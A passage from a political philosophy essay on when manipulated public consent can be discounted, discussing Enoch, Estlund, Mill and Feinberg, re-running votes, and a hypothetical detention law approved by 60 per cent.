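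His own test is whether an injustice to the person shaped her preference in the appropriate way. The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes accidents. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano for years, and the man comes to love playing it, that love is his own even though an injustice led to it. Autonomy comes in degrees, so consent counts for less when the injustice was worse or played a larger part in forming the preference. A preference may still be autonomous if it had two causes, each sufficient on its own, and only one was an injustice. This applies to Anna, who had her own reasons before the letter came.

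People who choose the best of several bad options are in a different position. A woman who becomes a man's third wife because her community would otherwise leave her single may be choosing sensibly, and taking that option away would add to the wrong. She has consented to marrying him rather than staying single, but not to having such poor options. The tenants in the Clear Fork Valley are more like her than like the hungry woman.

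Enoch has to judge how people treat one another, even though he avoids ranking what they want. He acknowledges this and expects liberals and Mormons to disagree about whether the women's upbringing was unjust. Two critics with different views of justice will therefore discount different people's consent. A feminist might discount approval of traditional marriage among women raised to obey. A libertarian who thinks taxation is theft might discount support for the welfare state among people who grew up paying for it. Enoch answers that critics can often rely on paradigmatic injustices, which they can identify without a controversial theory. That works for fraud or for evicting people who complain, but people who accuse each other of manipulation usually disagree about justice too.

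Enoch's test also seems too broad. A woman who campaigned for the vote in 1910 wanted it partly because the law unjustly denied it to her, so injustice shaped her preference too, and not by accident. Enoch can reply that he is concerned with preferences that adapt to injustice, and she was resisting it. That is reasonable, but someone then has to say which preferences are adaptations and which are resistance. Lenin might have called a vote for the moderate socialists adaptation, but many of the peasants who cast it thought they were voting for land.

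Enoch's account is much safer than Lukács's because he draws such a limited conclusion from it. In his view, an unjust history weakens one of the reasons against interfering with a choice, but it gives no reason to interfere. Other reasons against interfering remain, such as the drawbacks of state action and the difficulty of knowing why people want what they want. He leaves the question of how much weight sovereignty should carry to later work. He also allows that a person can make a suspect preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway. That is close to Geuss's rule, and it is a good argument for asking people again. But it seems the endorsement must be free of the same fault, so a stubborn critic could reject the endorsement too.

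Enoch thinks that lying to a music student about her prospects can weaken any consent she gives as a result, so approval of the detention law would count for less if it rested on false letters. The hardest question, still open, is whether true but frightening letters wrong the people who receive them. Somebody has to decide that before discounting their approval.

### Being right and being in charge

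A critic who gets all of this right still has no authority to act on it, according to the philosopher David Estlund. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and he calls inferring that power from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." As he puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than the doctor's expertise.

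If knowledge gave people authority, whoever held the true religion could rule everyone who doubted it. Estlund thinks a claim to expertise can support authority only if it is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, but many mistaken ones do. An atheist's objection to Catholic rule therefore counts even if Catholicism is true.

Estlund debated this with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought economists' judgement deserved more weight in politics. In Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argued that educated people might share some trait that distorts their moral judgement. Caplan had allowed for race, class, gender and religion in his research, but there could be biases that nobody has yet thought to look for. Estlund did not claim that such biases exist, because his argument needed only that reasonable citizens could suspect them. Those citizens have at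 least as much reason to suspect bias in someone who claims to know that other adults' minds have gone wrong.

Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities also boss people around, without knowing better, and that economists who block a tariff are protecting consumers from the majority. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepted that some bosses are legitimate but denied that knowing best makes them legitimate. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is still a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that appealing to general acceptability comes close to a circular defense of democracy.

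Caplan has a point against anyone who thinks numbers alone confer authority, but Estlund is not one of them. He writes that if fairness were all that mattered, flipping a coin would be as good as voting, and cheaper. His model is the jury. People should respect a verdict, within limits, even when it is wrong, because a trial is much better than chance at finding the truth. He thinks a democratic vote has authority for similar reasons, provided that it does better than a coin and that qualified points of view can accept it. Manipulation can therefore damage a vote's authority by making it a worse guide to what should be done, but whoever notices the manipulation does not gain the authority the vote loses.

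Estlund thinks it is confused to call his list of disqualified views elitist, since the most inclusive alternative would give Nazis a veto. That is fair, but much depends on who gets onto the list. If a government could add people under foreign influence, or a party could add workers with bourgeois illusions, those people's objections would carry no weight and the safeguard would be gone. So a claim that people have been manipulated should not by itself disqualify their objections to whoever makes it.

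### Who should judge

Courts usually have little stake in a result, although politicians often appoint the judges. Courts also publish their reasons, and a higher court can usually correct them. They are good at deciding whether someone broke a rule, but they have no special skill in working out what changed voters' minds.

Independent experts do have that skill, but they may share a political outlook or depend on the same funders, and they answer mainly to one another. If Estlund is right, they should give evidence to whoever decides rather than make the decision themselves.

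Randomly chosen citizens have the same mixture of interests as everyone else, and a panel drawn by lot is hard to pack. In Oregon, panels of about twenty voters have studied ballot measures for several days and written a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. Such panels depend heavily on whoever chooses the witnesses. A panel of 100 adults drawn after the government's campaign would also include about 60 supporters of the detention law, the people whose judgement is in question. Those supporters would at least hear the other side at length, which they could not do through the letters. But panel members go home afterwards and nobody can vote them out, so they are better suited to giving advice than to having the final say.

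The people affected have the largest stake because they live with the result. That is the main reason to let them decide their own affairs, though it would be a reason to exclude them from judging someone else's dispute. They usually know best what they want now, but they are poorly placed to say whether anything misled them. Participants in the AI experiments, for example, failed to spot false claims.

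These strengths suggest dividing the work. Experts can estimate the effect, a court can decide whether anyone broke a rule, a panel can agree on a fair account of the issue, and the people affected can answer the original question. Then nobody who finds manipulation also gets to say what people want instead.

One objection is that judges, experts and panel members have been influenced too, as has whoever checks them, and so on without end. Choosing the judge raises the same problem, because the law that appoints a court rests on approval that somebody may have manipulated.

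A point from Enoch answers part of this regress: presumably nobody's preferences are entirely self-created, yet some are autonomous, so having causes is not a defect. If it were, the charge of manipulation would apply to everyone, including the person who makes it. Someone who says that a judge has been manipulated must therefore identify a bad influence and show that it mattered, just as the judge must with the voters.

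I can't offer a complete answer to the rest of the regress on Estlund's behalf, because even if it stops at a procedure that all qualified views can accept, someone has to decide which views are qualified. But a legislature can reduce the problem by setting the standard and choosing the judge before anyone knows whom they will favour. Limiting the judge's power helps more. A biased judge who can order only one fresh vote can delay the voters' decision but not replace it, while one who can annul results as often as she likes could decide who governs.

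### From a label to an override

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the standard example of how far one may go to protect people from a mistake. A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the official should warn him and let him choose, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. For the same reason, Mill would require labels on poisons but not a doctor's certificate for every sale.

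Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly. Anyone who thinks a whole electorate is in that last state could use the exception to justify almost anything.

Joel Feinberg developed the idea in *Legal Paternalism*, a chapter of his book *Harm to Self* (1986). Suppose B, drunk and badly informed, agrees to let A do something dangerous to him. A soft paternalist would stop A until it was clear what B really wanted. The next morning B is sober, knows the risks and agrees again. A soft paternalist now has no reason to intervene, however foolish the agreement looks. A hard paternalist might still stop A for B's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* applies the same distinction to the bridge. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to die, a soft paternalist must let him cross.

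Asking the public again is like asking B again the next morning. The comparison is imperfect because B risks only himself, while a detention law mostly endangers suspects, who may never have supported it. A court that strikes down the law to protect suspects is not being paternalistic, and it need not claim that anyone manipulated the law's supporters. Stopping ministers from relying on approval they obtained by deceit is not paternalistic either. Feinberg says that when B's consent isn't genuine, stopping A prevents A from wronging B.

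Possible responses to manipulation can be put in order of how much they take out of people's hands, with more evidence needed at each step:

1. Disclose who is behind the influence. This requires evidence that someone hid it, but no proof that it worked. The industry's advertisements for data centres and the Chinese posts against them would both qualify.
2. Correct the claims and let the other side reply. Someone has to show that the claims were false or seriously misleading.
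3. Postpone the decision. There should be a plausible case that the influence could have changed the result, and that the decision would be hard to reverse.
4. Ask again. This requires a specific breach, a serious possibility that it affected enough people to cover the margin, and some way to repair the conditions.
5. Override the answer. There should be strong evidence that the harm is grave, that people would reject the decision if they understood it, and that there is no time or means to ask them.

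A rough calculation shows why asking people again will usually be enough. Let *p* be the chance that people would reject the detention law if nobody had misled them. Suppose the wrong result, whether keeping a law they would reject or repealing one they would keep, does 10 units of harm, and holding a new vote does 1. The expected harm is then 10*p* from leaving the result alone and 10(1 − *p*) from overriding it. If the new vote is sure to give the right result, asking again does 1 unit of harm, so it is the least harmful choice whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9.

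The new vote may also go wrong. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, asking again has an expected loss of 3 units and is the best option only when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the chance is 40 per cent, the expected loss is 5 units, and asking again is never better than the best alternative. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the case for asking again depends on repairing the conditions. The calculation also gives no value to people having the last word, and counting that would increase the loss from overriding them. Evidence of deceit is not enough to show that *p* is high, since people may still want the law after they learn of the deceit.

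Discounting opposition requires extra care. Estlund notes that consent given under threat is null, and that if a refusal could be null in the same way, the result would be morally equivalent to consent. A council that treated residents' refusal of a data centre as null would therefore gain a permission that nobody had given. Proof that Chinese accounts had misled opponents would justify asking those residents again, but not treating them as having agreed.

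### Objections to asking again

Governments can repeat a vote until they get the answer they want. In 2001 Irish voters rejected the European Union's Treaty of Nice by 54 per cent to 46. The government held a second referendum the next year, and voters approved the treaty by 63 per cent to 37. In the government's defence, it had first obtained a declaration on Irish neutrality, one of the voters' concerns, and turnout rose from 35 to 49 per cent. But it would hardly have held a second vote if voters had approved the treaty the first time.

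Repeating a vote helps whoever controls the repeats, even if every vote is honest. A proposal with a 30 per cent chance of passing in each vote has about a 66 per cent chance of passing at least once in three independent votes. To prevent this, the rules could allow only one repeat, ordered by someone other than the losing side, for a fault that would have led to a repeat whoever had won. The second result would then stand, as B's does. But a cheat could save the worst cheating for the second vote, and the authorities could then punish him without being able to undo the result.

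Someone also has to govern in the meantime. With a new law this is fairly easy because the old one can stay in force, although the delay does harm if the new law was urgently needed. With an elected office it is harder because the caretaker gains from every delay, as Romania's president did when the annulment extended his term. Setting a fixed date for the new vote and limiting the caretaker to routine business would reduce the problem, but an emergency before that date may require more than routine decisions.

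Pervasive AI persuasion is the most worrying difficulty. If most voters talk to an AI system every day, and its owner or the government shapes what it tells them, there may be no better conditions for asking them again. Voters might even use the same system to explain the court's honest account of the law. Delay would help if the persuasion stopped, since in the British experiments the effect of a single conversation had mostly faded after five to ten months. But those experiments did not test the effect of years of daily conversation.

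This objection does not help the case for overriding, because judges, officials and experts would be using the same systems. Re-asking also requires only that no one side controls most of the influence on voters, not that voters be free of influence, which they never have been. Rival systems might balance each other well enough for a second vote to be informative. If one government or company controlled most of what people heard, another vote would settle little, and it would be better to break that control directly. For example, a legislature could forbid ministers to use AI to hold private conversations with voters about the ministers' own bills. That would restrict the persuader without anyone having to decide which voters had been fooled.

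### The government with 60 per cent

The critic of the detention law can begin by asking ministers to publish their letters, with the names removed. This requires no proof of manipulation, and it would finally give opponents a text to answer. A court could then order a check of a random sample of perhaps 1,000 letters. If the letters are accurate but alarming, and no rule forbids alarming letters, the critic should argue against the law while accepting that 60 per cent of people approve of it.

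Even if many letters were false, the rise from 48 to 60 per cent can't show how much difference they made. It would have been better to require the government beforehand to withhold letters from a few per cent of adults, chosen at random. Surveying 2,000 of them and 2,000 people who got letters would measure the difference to within about 3 points. If approval were 50 per cent among those without letters and 60 per cent among the rest, the letters would have added about 10 points, or perhaps more, since people without letters may have heard about them from friends.

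Ministers could no longer cite the 60 per cent, but the critic could not say that the public opposed the law. The chance that an informed public would reject it might be 30 or 50 per cent, and no evidence puts it above 90. This uncertainty is a reason to postpone the law and ask the public again, with a plain account of each side's best arguments and of what was wrong with the letters.

If 56 per cent then approve, the critic has lost the argument about manipulation. He may still think the law unjust, and a court may still strike it down to protect suspects, but neither could claim to carry out what the public really wants. If 40 per cent approve and 45 per cent disapprove, ministers can no longer claim public support, and the critic can say without guessing that more people oppose the law than support it.
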